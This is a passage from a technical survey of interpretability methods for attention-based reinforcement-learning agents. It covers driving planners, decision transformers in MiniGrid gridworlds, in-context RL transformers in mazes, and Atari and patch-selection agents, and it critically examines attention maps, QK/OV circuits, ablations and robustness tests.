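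Driving agents with several layers are closer to the recurrent case. *PlanT* (2022) describes a planner that represents the scene as a list of objects, and reports that its attention weights identify the objects most relevant to a safe route more reliably than convolutional planners do. Its successor, PlanT 2.0, has eight layers with eight attention heads each. After the first layer, a token labelled as one car can contain information about others. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026), which examines PlanT 2.0, therefore distinguishes between how strongly attention passes on information from an object and the object's causal effect on the output.

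In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested whether showing people a model's attention increased their trust in the model and reliance on it. They used tasks where attention does agree with feature importance, and concluded that attention still fails as an explanation. This is evidence about users and does not settle what drives the network.

### A simpler rule that fits better

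Even a correlation in the expected direction can support the wrong explanation. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example in agents that learn from recorded data to reach goals in a maze. The agent receives its goal g as a list of distances from 256 landmarks. Its attention layer forms a query from the agent's state s and attends to the landmarks.

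Such a layer could in principle plan a route. The shortest path from s to g that passes through a landmark a_i has the length

$$\hat d(s,g) = \min_i \big[\, d(a_i, s) + d(a_i, g) \,\big]$$

An agent that planned this way should attend to the landmark with the smallest sum. The researchers checked 4,096 state-goal pairs in each of two agents trained from different seeds. The landmark with the smallest sum received 1.59 and 1.43 times the attention expected by chance, which looks like modest support for planning.

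They then tried a rule that ignores where the agent is and always picks the landmark nearest the goal. In the two agents, that landmark received 2.52 and 1.85 times the attention expected by chance. The agents were apparently attending to the area around the goal, and landmarks on the shortest path got extra attention because they are often in that area. Path lengths are consistent with this. A route through the most-attended landmark was 9.0 and 11.8 maze cells long in the two agents, compared with 5.4 through the best landmark and 11.3 through a random one. With 256 landmarks, even 2.52 times chance is less than 1% of the attention.

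The attention layer raised the success rate in one large maze by 23 percentage points. But when the agent also received an explicit code for its own position, the layer added only about 9 points, a gain that could be due to chance. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the query, which gives the network a better representation of where the agent is, and a map of attention over landmarks would not show this effect.

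The same check would be easy to run on driving agents. Benabdelouahad and colleagues' risk score depends on both distance and closing speed, so an agent that only attends to nearby cars would show a positive correlation with risk. The researchers controlled for the number of road users in view, which lowered the correlation only from 0.262 to 0.247, but they did not control for distance. If distance alone predicted attention as well as the risk score did, there would be no reason to say that the agent recognises danger.

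### Questions that attention weights can answer

Attention weights are useful for ruling out a vehicle's influence on the agent's action. In the intersection agent, a vehicle with a weight near zero in both heads adds almost nothing to the decoder's input, unless its value vector is extremely large. Removing it would leave the other weights nearly unchanged. If the agent hits a car that had near-zero weight in the seconds before the crash, the encoder and the QK circuit are the first places to look for the fault. In a network with several attention layers, the researcher has to check every layer before drawing this conclusion.

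Weights can also show whether a change in training altered what agents attend to, if the agents process the same observations and there are several training runs for each condition. Benabdelouahad and colleagues recommend such comparisons to verify reward functions. A comparison could catch a clear failure, such as an agent that gives other road users no weight despite a penalty for getting too close to them. But it can't show that the reward function works as intended, because an agent may attend to a car and still not brake for it.

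The direction and size of a vehicle's effect on the action also depend on the OV circuit. Researchers who record attention weights could save the value vectors in the same run and report what each vehicle adds to the gap between two actions, or to the steering and acceleration outputs. If the decoder is nonlinear, they could remove one vehicle at a time and rerun the network.

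## Gridworld agents that read target rewards and past states

Joseph Bloom (2023), in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, went beyond attention weights by examining both the QK and OV circuits of one attention head in a small gridworld agent. Bloom also ablated each head to see what the agent did without it. The agent is a decision transformer, so its outputs mean something different from the intersection driver's.

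### Target rewards as an input

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, proposed treating reinforcement learning as the prediction of a sequence. They start from recorded episodes and label each step t with its reward-to-go, the sum of all rewards from that step to the end of the episode:

$$\hat R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} r_{k+1}$$

An episode then becomes a row of tokens, three for each step:

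$$\hat R_0,\; s_0,\; a_0,\; \hat R_1,\; s_1,\; a_1,\; \dots$$

The state token s_t holds the observation. Each of the three kinds of token has its own linear embedding, and the network adds a learned vector for the time step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the order within each step a convention, but a mask must always keep the network from attending to later states and actions when it predicts an action. Training makes the recorded actions more likely by minimising

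$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid \hat R_0, s_0, a_0, \dots, \hat R_t, s_t)$$

When the trained network acts, a person chooses the first reward-to-go. If that target is 10 and the agent's first action earns 3, the next reward-to-go is 7. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this loop and notes that training uses no value function, policy gradient or critic. The method can still work well. On Breakout, with 1% of a large set of recorded play, the decision transformer scored 267.5, compared with 211.1 for an established method that learns action values from recordings.

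Unlike an agent that learns by trial and error, a decision transformer never acts during training. If it learned the recordings perfectly, its policy for a single observation would be

$$\pi(a \mid s, \hat R) \;\propto\; P(a \mid s)\, P(\hat R \mid s, a)$$

The first factor is how often the recorded agents took the action, and the second is how often that action led to the target reward. Given a target of −1, the network should therefore imitate agents that were about to fail.

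This can differ sharply from choosing the best action. Suppose the recorded agents, when next to a moving obstacle, stepped forward half the time and waited the other half. Waiting always led to a final reward of 0.90. Stepping forward led to 0.95 60% of the time and to a crash, worth −1, the other 40%. With a target of 0.95, the decision transformer always steps forward, because waiting never produced that reward. A Q-network would wait, since the average reward for stepping forward is 0.17.

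### A room with moving obstacles

Bloom's agent moves through a square room in MiniGrid, a package of simple gridworld tasks. In the Dynamic Obstacles task, it has to reach a green goal square in the corner while balls move at random. It can turn left, turn right or go forward. Walking into a wall or a ball ends the episode with a reward of −1. Reaching the goal earns up to 1, with less for a slower route, and running out of time earns 0. Because the only reward comes at the end, the reward-to-go stays the same throughout an episode.

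Bloom first trained an agent with PPO, the policy-gradient method used for some of the driving agents, and stored the episodes it produced during training, including both failures and successes. Bloom then trained decision transformers of several sizes on these episodes and chose one with a single layer, two heads and 128-dimensional embeddings. Its only inputs are the current reward token and the current state token.

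Its behaviour changes with the target:

| Behaviour | Target −1 | Target 0 | Target 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids walls | yes | yes | yes |
| Avoids obstacles | no | yes | yes |
| Avoids the goal | yes | yes | no |

At these three targets, the agent's average reward was close to the target. Between them it was much less accurate, probably because few of the recorded episodes had low positive rewards. With a target of 0.3, for example, the agent tended to earn closer to 0.8. The table also shows that the agent found only one of the two ways to earn −1. The other was to walk into a wall.

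Bloom removed layer normalisation and the activation functions in the embeddings so that contributions to the actions would add up. The network reads the action from the state token alone, and its three logits are

$$\ell = W_U\big(x_S + h^{(0)} + h^{(1)} + m\big)$$

Here x_S is the embedding of the state token, h⁽⁰⁾ and h⁽¹⁾ are the outputs of the two heads, and m is the output of the feed-forward layer. x_S reaches the logits directly, like the ego vehicle's embedding in the driving network. The feed-forward layer takes the sum of the other three terms as input, so m still depends on them nonlinearly.

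Since only differences between logits matter, Bloom mostly measured each component's effect on the logit for "forward" minus the logit for "right". This leaves out the third action, "left", but its logit was strongly correlated with the logit for "right".

### Numbers for walls, balls and goals

MiniGrid describes each square in the agent's 7 × 7 view with three numbers, for the kind of object, its colour and its state, such as whether a door is open. Bloom fed these numbers in directly. For the square ahead, the direct path multiplies the object number by 0.27 and the colour number by −0.742 to give a contribution to forward minus right:

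| Square ahead | Object | Colour | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 × 1 − 0.742 × 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | 0.27 × 2 − 0.742 × 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.27 × 6 − 0.742 × 2 | 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 0.27 × 8 − 0.742 × 1 | 1.42 |

The direct path strongly discourages walking into walls, mildly encourages entering the goal, and hardly distinguishes an obstacle from an empty square. It identifies a wall mostly by its grey colour, which happens to have the largest number of any colour.

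The code numbers also restrict what the network can learn, because two weights determine the effects of all three objects. Relative to an empty square, the effect of an obstacle is 0.26 times the effect of a wall plus 0.68 times the effect of the goal, for any weights. The direct path can therefore attract the agent to the goal and repel it from obstacles only if it repels the agent from walls at least 2.6 times as strongly as it attracts the agent to the goal. In the trained network this ratio is 3.0, so an obstacle contributes −0.13 relative to an empty square.

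Bloom wrote that an obstacle looks to such a network like three quarters of a goal. Earlier versions of the agent learned to avoid obstacles and then avoided the goal as well. Bloom fixed this by showing the last step of each episode more often during training. A cleaner solution is one-hot coding, which gives each kind of object its own input that is either 0 or 1. In a later comment, Bloom reported that a better coding gave mostly similar results that were a little easier to interpret. The original coding therefore explains some of the odd weights and the avoidance of the goal, but probably not the general division of work in the network.

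### The obstacle-avoidance circuit

In each head, the state token can attend only to the reward token and to itself, so a single difference between scores determines both attention weights:

$$\alpha_{\text{reward}} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(e_{\text{state}} - e_{\text{reward}})}$$

According to Bloom, head 1 makes the agent avoid obstacles. An object ahead lowers the reward token's attention score, which shifts attention to the state token. The OV circuit then maps the object's number to a lower logit for "forward".

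Bloom gives the weights for the square ahead. In the QK circuit they are −0.244 for the object number and −0.217 for the colour number. In the OV circuit they are −0.864 and 0.168. Multiplying them by MiniGrid's numbers gives:

| Square ahead | Score of the reward token | "Forward" logit, at full attention to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | −0.24 | −0.86 |
| Wall | −1.57 | −0.89 |
| Obstacle | −1.90 | −4.85 |
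| Goal | −2.17 | −6.74 |

The numbers for obstacles fit Bloom's description. This example assumes that the head divides its attention equally when the square ahead is empty, and that only the reward token's score changes. An obstacle lowers that score by 1.65, which raises attention to the state token from 50% to 84%. The square's contribution to "forward" falls from −0.43 to −4.07. With attention fixed at 50%, it would still fall to −2.42, so the OV circuit alone accounts for more than half of the drop in this example.

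The size of the shift is uncertain, however. Bloom doesn't state whether the plotted QK weights already include the division by √64 that scales the scores. If they don't, attention to the state token rises only to 55%. Bloom also doesn't report the state token's score, which matters just as much as the reward token's and also changes with what is ahead.

The target also complicates the QK circuit, because the reward token's embedding is the target multiplied by a fixed vector, plus the vector for the time step. If the plotted weights use only the fixed vector, one has to multiply them by the target. At a target of −1 they change sign, so an obstacle draws attention towards the reward token and away from the part of the head that discourages going forward. This would help explain why the agent stops avoiding obstacles at −1. At a target of 0 the fixed vector's term disappears, but the agent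 still avoids obstacles, so the shift in attention can't be the whole mechanism.

Bloom's claim that attending less to the reward token discourages going forward is less well supported. Bloom infers this from projecting the token's embedding directly onto the actions, which gives a contribution of about 1.13 to forward minus right. The network reads the actions only from the state token, so anything from the reward token first has to pass through a head's W_V and W_O, which could shrink or reverse that contribution. Computing W_U W_O W_V for the reward token would show whether they do.

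The goal is the hardest case to explain with the circuit. At a target of 0.9, the agent enters the goal, although the square ahead lowers "forward" even more for the goal than for an obstacle. The direct path's 1.42 seems too small to compensate, though it measures forward minus right and so cannot be added directly to the OV numbers. Other squares must contribute. The goal is always in a corner, so an agent facing it also sees a recognisable arrangement of walls. The square ahead supplies only 2 of the 147 inputs, and Bloom found that the network reads many of the others.

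### What each component prevents

The ablations support the claim that head 1 prevents collisions, whatever the exact route. Bloom placed the agent in a particular situation, replaced one component's output with its average and recorded the probability of going forward:

| Ablated component | Target | Situation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | −1 | facing the goal from above | about 0 | 0.48 |
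| Head 1 | 0.9 | facing an obstacle | about 0 | 0.90 |
| Feed-forward layer | −1 | facing the goal from the left | about 0 | 0.88 |

Replacing the outputs with zeros gave similar results. Bloom's caption for the last case mentions an obstacle, but the heading and text describe the goal.

Ablating a head also changes the output of the feed-forward layer, which tends to amplify what the heads add. Without head 1, the feed-forward layer pushes less against going forward, so the figure of 0.90 combines this change with the loss of the head's own contribution. To separate the two effects, one could remove head 1's output from the sum that reaches the logits but keep it in the feed-forward layer's input.

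The agent uses different components to avoid the goal depending on which side it approaches from, though a person would call this one behaviour. The goal square never moved, so the agent never had to learn a general idea of the goal, and it sees different arrangements of walls from above and from the left. Bloom connects this with the hypothesis that a network learns interpretable features only when its training situations are varied enough. Moving the goal during training would test that hypothesis.

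Three examples can't show how reliably a component has a given function. The clear division of labour surprised a commenter on the post, and Bloom replied that it was unexpected and that there was no strong reason to expect it in larger models. Bloom had also tuned the training to make the network as interpretable as possible. The post fairly describes the results as "proof of concept (and practice!)" rather than rigorous evidence. The ablations do show that head 1 matters in at least one dangerous situation, which an attention map could not show.

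### Matching an object seen earlier

MemoryDT, the decision transformer that Bloom and Bailey tested with decoy objects, has three layers with eight heads each and remembers several steps. Its task is also in MiniGrid. The key or ball it sees at the start serves as its instruction, and the correct turn at the end of the corridor depends on which side holds the matching object:

| Instruction | Object on the left | Object on the right | Correct turn |
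|---|---|---|---|
| key | key | ball | left |
| key | ball | key | right |
| ball | key | ball | right |
| ball | ball | key | left |

With suitable labels, the correct turn is the exclusive-or of the instruction and the arrangement at the junction. Changing either one always reverses the correct turn, so neither is useful without the other.

No weighted sum of the instruction and the arrangement can solve the task. Suppose each added a fixed amount to a score, and the agent turned left when the score was positive. The first and last rows would then need positive scores, and the two middle rows negative ones. But each pair of rows contains each instruction once and each arrangement once, so the two pairs must have the same total score, which is impossible if one total is positive and the other negative. The network must therefore combine the two facts nonlinearly, either in a feed-forward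 layer or by using one of them to change where a head attends.

The target adds a third fact. The recordings include failed episodes, and with a target of 0 MemoryDT mostly prefers the wrong object.

Bloom and Bailey avoided the earlier problem with code numbers. Every possible item in the agent's view, such as a key at position (2, 6), has its own learned vector f, and the embedding of an observation is the sum of the vectors for the items present:

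$$O_t = \sum_{i,j,c} I_t(i,j,c)\, f_{i,j,c}$$

I_t(i, j, c) is 1 if item c is at position (i, j) and 0 otherwise. Positions are relative to the agent, so the same key has a different vector after the agent turns. The network starts with no link between these vectors, so it has to learn that a key seen from two angles can represent the same instruction.

### The instruction feature

To check whether it had learned this, Bloom and Bailey compared the directions of all the vectors for keys and balls. The vectors for positions where the instruction can appear formed a group. Bloom and Bailey then applied principal component analysis to this group. This method finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which it varies next most, and so on.

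The first component separated keys from balls at every position in the group. It accounted for 60% of the variance among six vectors, and the first two components together accounted for about 85%. Six unrelated vectors in a 256-dimensional space would vary in five directions, with roughly a fifth of the variance in each, so 60% is well above chance. This is less impressive because Bloom and Bailey chose the vectors for being related. They could not find a clear meaning for the second component. Principal components are always at right angles to one another, so they may not match the network's features, which need not be.

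MemoryDT used one direction to represent the arrangement of the two objects at the junction as seen from the start, and a nearly unrelated direction for their arrangement as seen from the end of the corridor. It had apparently learned a fairly general representation of the instruction but not of the arrangement.

Bloom and Bailey used the direction of the first component to choose their decoys. If the instruction was a key, they added balls at (0, 5) and (4, 2), where the instruction appears only after the agent has moved or turned. No recorded episode contained such a scene. At best, the two decoys together had 92% of the effect of a real swap.

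A single decoy should have produced about half the effect, and in roughly half of the cases it did. But in one case, adding a key at (0, 5) produced 43% of the effect and adding a key at (4, 2) only 3%. Bloom and Bailey also set the embedding's value along the instruction direction by hand. In some situations, the preference for left over right changed in proportion to this value, and in others it followed an S-shaped curve with a threshold. They suspect that different mechanisms read the same feature in different situations.

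In one arrangement of the objects at the junction, reversing the feature at the highest target did not reverse the preferred turn. MemoryDT has therefore learned exclusive-or only approximately, even though it usually acts correctly.

Part of the decoy result follows from how the network adds its inputs. Each decoy has a known vector, so one can calculate exactly how far it moves the observation's embedding along the instruction direction. The response of the rest of the network has to be measured, and the prediction about it mostly succeeded. The experiment would be stronger with a control in which the decoys have equally long vectors that barely point along this direction. If those decoys also changed the turn, the explanation would be wrong or at least incomplete.

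The decoys also worked on a second model with a different kind of feed-forward layer, in some cases having a stronger effect than a real swap. Since both models were trained on the same recordings, this suggests that the feature reflects something about the data rather than an accident of one training run. A model trained on another agent's episodes might not have it.

### The unopened circuits in MemoryDT

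The instruction is visible in the first observation, and the model has to use it several steps later. Attention must carry it there, because only attention moves information between tokens in a transformer. Bloom and Bailey left these circuits for future work. In a comment on their post, Bloom says that they treated the circuits as a black box and argues that knowing the features can reveal a good deal on its own.

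The feature shows which observations the model treats as equivalent, but it doesn't explain the more interesting half of the task. The network has to combine the instruction with the arrangement at the junction somewhere, and its three layers of eight heads have 729 routes through attention alone. A good place to start would be multiplying the instruction direction by each first-layer head's W_O W_V, to see which heads can pass it on. The QK circuits would show whether the state token at the junction attends to the first observation. Patching those heads' value vectors for the first observation would then test whether they carry the instruction.

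Such work on decision transformers is still uncommon. *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (2024), which splits an action with several parts into separate tokens, notes that fewer tools exist for these models than for language models. It concludes from attention maps that a state in which the agent attacks influences the attack action, but attention maps alone cannot establish that influence.

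### Memories that hold more than experience

MemoryDT has to recall one object, whereas the transformers that Fang and Rajan (2025) studied in *From Memories to Maps* read a whole record of exploration in an unfamiliar environment and then have to find the way to a reward. They have three layers with four heads each. Each step of the exploration becomes one memory token containing a state, an action, the next state and the reward. The last token is a query containing the agent's current state, and the network predicts the next action from it.

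The inputs do not include a target reward. Fang and Rajan trained the networks with supervised learning, using the optimal action as the label for each query. They call the result in-context reinforcement learning because the network uses rewards in its record to choose actions in a new environment without changing its weights. But they did not use reward to train the weights, so the findings may not apply to agents that learn by trial and error.

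One network learned 5 × 5 gridworlds in which the goal moved between tasks. Another learned tree-shaped mazes with up to 127 places. Each place was represented by ten random numbers that changed with every task, so the networks could not memorise locations. After finding the reward once in a new gridworld, the first network reached it almost as well as possible. When the record contained only a roundabout route, it took the shortest path in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% by chance.

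#### Angles in the gridworld

Fang and Rajan trained linear decoders, similar to the probes used on the Sokoban agent, and tested them on new environments. In the gridworld, the decoders could recover the query state's position and the angle to the goal from the query token by the second layer. The memory tokens contained the same two quantities for the states they recorded. A single recorded step doesn't reveal where the goal is, so each token held information beyond the step that produced it.

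Fang and Rajan then masked selected memories so that the query token could not attend to them. This hardly affected the decision in the first and third layers. In the second layer, performance fell when they masked memories near the agent or the goal, but not those in between. They propose that the network first works out a map from neighbouring steps, then compares the positions of agent and goal in the second layer and moves in the resulting direction.

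A decoder could also predict the value of a state, defined by the number of steps to the goal. It did even better when value was defined by straight-line distance, although the agent cannot move diagonally. The network apparently represents the geometry of the room, which is enough to estimate values, so a successful decoder does not prove that a network computes action values.

#### Marked paths in the maze

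At all but six of the 127 places in a full maze, the best action is to go back towards the root or, at the goal, to stay. The other six are on the path from the root to the goal, where the agent has to choose between left and right. Without reward information, the network usually goes back, except at the root.

Decoders could read both whether the recorded step lay on the path from root to goal and the inverse action, the one that would undo the step, from the memory tokens in this network. Fang and Rajan reported balanced accuracy, which counts both classes equally, because a decoder could otherwise score well by always answering that the step was off the path.

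Information in a token need not affect the decision, so they also restricted the last layer's attention:

| Memories that the query token may attend to in the last layer | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|
| all that involve the current state | none |
| those on the path, moving towards the goal | none |
| those on the path, moving away from the goal | none |
| those not on the path | worse decisions |

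In the second and third rows, the memories also have to involve the current state. The third row is the most informative because its memories record steps away from the goal, so the agent now needs the inverse of the recorded action. This supports the idea that the network uses the inverse action it has stored in the token. The test does not show that the "on the path" mark causes the choice, because memories on and off the path also record different steps. Removing only the mark from the tokens would test that.

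The marks seem to spread through the layers. Decoders could identify path memories close to the goal or far from it before they could identify those in the middle. Fang and Rajan suggest that the memory tokens connect neighbouring steps before the query token uses them.

They conclude that the networks use neither standard value learning nor path planning. Their evidence rules out planning at the moment of decision, since the query token can ignore the intermediate states. However, the networks mark a path from the goal back to the root earlier and store it in the memories, which still looks a lot like planning. A circuit analysis that examined only the final token's attention would therefore miss most of the computation.

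Fang and Rajan selected the best of several training runs for each task. They intervened on whole layers and did not separate the heads into QK and OV circuits. Longer networks and uncorrelated state codes gave similar attribution patterns in the mazes, which makes the general account more credible but doesn't identify the weights responsible.

Other transformers can run a textbook algorithm. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) construct weights that make a simplified attention layer, without a softmax, perform SARSA, a method that learns action values, or an actor-critic update. When they trained networks to imitate such an algorithm on small random tasks, the networks recovered the constructed weights. Fang and Rajan's networks only had to produce the right action, by any method, which may be why they learned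 a different one.

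## Agents that play Atari, racing games and chess

The circuits of the driving network begin at named features, such as a vehicle's speed. An agent that plays from a screen or a chessboard receives no list of objects. It attends to regions of an image or squares of a board, and the network has to infer what each one contains. How far back a researcher can trace the QK and OV circuits therefore depends on the layers before the attention layer.

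### An Atari agent that queries the screen

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, placed an attention layer between the screen and the policy of an agent that plays Atari games. At every step, the agent goes through this sequence:

1. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, reduces the frame of 210 × 160 pixels to a grid of 27 × 20 locations.
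2. A convolutional LSTM, a recurrent layer with a memory at each location, outputs 128 numbers per location. Eight of them are the location's key and 120 are its value.
3. The agent appends the same 64 numbers to the key and to the value. They encode where the location is on the screen and never change.
4. A second LSTM, the one that chooses the actions, supplies four queries from its state at the previous step, one for each head.
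5. Each head compares its query with all 540 keys, applies a softmax and returns the weighted sum of the values.
6. The four sums pass through two ordinary layers to the second LSTM, together with the queries, the previous action and the previous reward. The LSTM's state then determines the action probabilities and an estimate of the return.

This agent has no direct path, so the policy gets information about the current frame only through the four sums. Together they contain 736 numbers, compared with 69,120 in the grid.

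A weighted sum over the grid is the same in whatever order one lists the locations, so on its own it would tell the policy that a ghost is on the screen but not where. The driving network avoids this problem because each vehicle's coordinates are among its features. In the Atari agent, the 64 fixed numbers do that job. They are products of waves of different frequencies across the height h and width w of the grid, such as

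$$S_{ij,(u,v)} = \cos(\pi u i / h)\,\cos(\pi v j / w)$$

for the location in row i and column j. The score of a location is then a sum of two terms:

$$e_{ij} = \underbrace{\sum_{c=1}^{8} q_c\, K_{ij,c}}_{\text{what}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{c=1}^{64} q_{8+c}\, S_{ij,c}}_{\text{where}}$$

For a given query, the first term depends on what the image shows at that location, and the second depends only on the location itself. If the last 64 entries of a query are zero, the head attends to a certain kind of object wherever it is, and the policy can get the object's position from the position numbers in the sum. If the first eight entries are zero, the head attends to a fixed place, and the policy can detect what is there. A query can also combine the two, for example to make the head attend to enemies in one corner.

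Mott and colleagues coloured their attention maps red if the "what" term was larger and blue if the "where" term was. In the racing game Enduro, one head scanned the horizon using a mix of the two, then switched to "what" once it began tracking a car. Another used mostly "where" to attend to the road just ahead of the player.

The colours can mislead, because only differences between scores affect attention. Suppose two locations both have a "what" term of 6, and their "where" terms are 1 and 3. Both locations appear red on the map, but position alone gives the second 7.4 times the weight of the first. Subtracting each term's average over the grid before comparing the terms would mostly fix this.

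### Tests of the Atari agent

The agent's scores are now of historical interest. Mott and colleagues trained one agent per game on 57 games and expressed each score as a percentage of a human player's:

| Agent | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 407.1% | 1649.0% |
| Feed-forward baseline | 284.5% | 1479.5% |
| Recurrent baseline | 45.0% | 1222.0% |

In 2019, therefore, reducing the screen to four weighted sums did not lower performance on average, though individual games varied enormously. The attention agent reached 546.5% on Seaquest, where the feed-forward baseline reached 8.5%, but only 2.1% on Battle Zone, where the baseline reached 151.9%. The recurrent baseline scored below 30% in nearly half of the games, including 2% on Pong, so outscoring it means little.

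Four experiments tested the agent's attention. In the first, the researchers retrained the agent on seven games with learned queries that stayed fixed during play. The median score fell from 541.1% to 274.7%, and the agent did worse on every game except Seaquest. A head with a fixed query responds to the same features throughout play, so the drop indicates that it matters for the query to depend on the agent's memory.

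In the second, they pasted the image of an enemy fish into Seaquest at a time and place where none appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The shot had no effect because the fish existed only in the pixels, and the agent turned back and fired again. This is a real intervention, and since all visual information passes through the attention layer, the fish must have influenced the action through that layer. But the evidence is one illustrated sequence, and it does not identify the head responsible.

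The third experiment removed every attention weight below a tenth of the head's largest weight and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. Scores in Breakout, Ms. Pacman, Seaquest and Space Invaders did not drop, so readers of the attention maps can ignore the dim areas, at least in those four games.

In Ms. Pacman, one head's attention runs along the corridors in front of the player, which Mott and colleagues describe as scanning possible future paths. They blurred the frame at one point after another and measured the change in the outputs. Blurring the scanned path mainly changed the estimated return, while blurring the region another head attended to had more effect on the action probabilities. The agent evidently uses information from the corridors, but this doesn't show that it plans by comparing routes, because a head that only looks for ghosts in nearby corridors might produce the same results.

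They also describe "tripwires", spots of attention at a distance from the player. When a bullet in Space Invaders crosses one, the agent moves away. Pasting in bullets that stop just short of or just beyond the spot would test this, as with the fish.

### Why the products stop before the pixels

Convolution is linear, so a convolutional layer without activation functions could be one more factor in the product of weights. The activation functions between the layers are an obstacle to this, as in the driving network, and the LSTMs are a bigger one. An LSTM multiplies signals by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that it computes from other signals, so the effect of one pixel depends on other pixels and on earlier frames.

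Memory also makes it harder to tell which part of the image a location represents. With the filter sizes that Mott and colleagues list, the key and value of one location depend on an area of 36 × 36 pixels in the current frame. At each step, the convolutional LSTM can pass information to neighbouring locations, 8 pixels away. After ten steps, a location may hold information about something that was 80 pixels outside its area. A bright spot on the attention map shows which location's memory the agent read, but that memory may be about something other than the pixels under the spot.

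Queries depend on even earlier inputs. A three-layer network computes each query from the state of an LSTM, which depends on everything the agent has attended to since the episode began. The counterpart of M would have to compare the current frame's pixels with the whole history of play. Software can compute the slopes for a single moment, but the current frame alone has 100,800 input numbers.

Only the short stretch around the attention layer remains exact. The score is a dot product, and each location adds its attention weight times a fixed matrix times its value to the first layer after attention. A researcher can therefore still write down both circuits between the grid and that layer. The eight key channels have no labels, though, so the researcher would have to find out by experiment what each one responds to.

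### Ten patches and their coordinates

Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, went to the opposite extreme and made the layers around attention as small as possible. Their agent cuts a 96 × 96 colour image into 529 overlapping patches of 7 × 7 pixels. Each patch is a list p of 147 colour values. Every patch i then votes on every patch j with the score

$$e_{ij} = \frac{(W_k\, p_i + b_k)\cdot(W_q\, p_j + b_q)}{\sqrt{147}}$$

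in which, contrary to the usual naming, the voter supplies the key. A softmax over j divides one vote per patch among all 529. The agent adds up the votes, keeps the ten patches with the most, and discards the rest. The controller, an LSTM with only 16 units, receives the coordinates of those ten patches and nothing else.

Each chosen patch gives the controller only two numbers, its row and its column, because the attention layer has no value matrix to produce a learned value vector. A patch's content can affect the action only through whether the patch is chosen and, if the controller receives the patches in order of importance, through its rank. A fireball and a monster in the same place at the same rank therefore give the controller the same input. Explaining the agent then requires explaining only how patches are selected and what the LSTM does with the twenty coordinates.

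The patch selection is unusually easy to inspect because nothing nonlinear comes before the scores. The matrix W_kᵀW_q/√147 is an exact QK circuit between individual pixel values. It has 147 × 147 entries but a rank of at most four, since the keys and queries have four numbers each. The bias b_k adds a rating that patch j gets equally from every voter. If that rating dominates the score, the vote amounts to little more than a colour detector. Tang and colleagues do not report how large the rating is compared with the rest of the score, but they do show example patches. The patches with the most votes contain fire or the red and white markers at bends in the road.

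Choosing the top ten patches is not a differentiable step, so the researchers could not train the agent with gradients. They used an evolution strategy, which tries 256 variants of the agent's 3,667 parameters at a time and moves towards those that score best. Gradient-based attribution fails for the same reason. A tiny change to a pixel doesn't change which patches are chosen, so the gradient of the action with respect to every pixel is zero except at exact ties. To find which pixels affect this agent's actions, one has to make changes large enough to alter the selection.

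The agent solved both of its tasks. In CarRacing, it steers a car seen from above around a random track, and it averaged 914 points, above the 900 needed to solve the task. In DoomTakeCover, it dodges fireballs, and it averaged 1,125, above the required 750. In CarRacing, it attended mostly to the left edge of the road, which makes sense because the track always runs anticlockwise.

In DoomTakeCover, the agent also attended to the portrait of the player's character at the bottom of the screen. Tang and colleagues suspect that the agent uses the portrait as an anchor for estimating distances to fireballs. This seems doubtful, because the portrait never moves, so its coordinates add nothing that the controller could not learn as a constant. The agent may select the portrait only because it has to choose ten patches even when fewer than ten matter, much as attention weights have to sum to 1.

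### Changes to the scenery

If irrelevant scenery never reaches the controller, changing it should not matter. Tang and colleagues tested this by altering the games without retraining the agents. In CarRacing, they changed the colours of the road and grass, put black bars at the sides of the screen, or added a red blob. The table gives average scores over 100 episodes with standard deviations:

| Agent | Original | Colours | Bars | Blob |
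|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch selection | 914 ± 15 | 866 ± 112 | 900 ± 35 | 898 ± 53 |
| World model | 901 ± 37 | 655 ± 353 | 166 ± 137 | 446 ± 299 |
| Genetic algorithm | 859 ± 79 | 442 ± 362 | 675 ± 254 | 833 ± 135 |
| PPO | 865 ± 159 | 505 ± 464 | 615 ± 217 | 855 ± 172 |

The world-model agent compresses the entire frame before it chooses an action, so its inputs include scenery. In DoomTakeCover, its score fell from 959 to between 218 and 243 when the researchers raised the walls, changed the floor or added text. The patch agent's score stayed between 934 and 1,120.

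These differences are large, but the researchers concede that they chose changes that suit attention-based agents. They also did not test an agent that selects patches in the same way and passes on their contents, so it is unclear whether the robustness comes from attention or from passing on only the patches' coordinates.

The agent failed under other changes. When the researchers drew a second, fake road beside the real one, the agent crossed over and drove on the fake road. With online videos as the background, it stopped at a cat in one of the videos. With random noise as the background, its average score was −58.

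Tang and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch on the noisy background. These agents attended only to noise and never to the road, yet they averaged 452 points with five patches, 577 with ten and 660 with twenty. The researchers call this a noise-avoiding policy. The controller apparently uses the coordinates of the noisy patches to infer where the road is not, and more patches outline the road better. A person looking at the attention map would wrongly conclude that the agent ignores the road, when it has learned to infer the road's position.

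### Attention that the network never computes

Researchers also use "attention" for something they calculate after the network has run. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of attention in Atari agents that have no attention layer. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among the neurons of the previous layer, then the layer before that, until every pixel has a share. They then added up the shares of the pixels that belong to the ball, the paddle or the bricks to get each object's percentage of the total.

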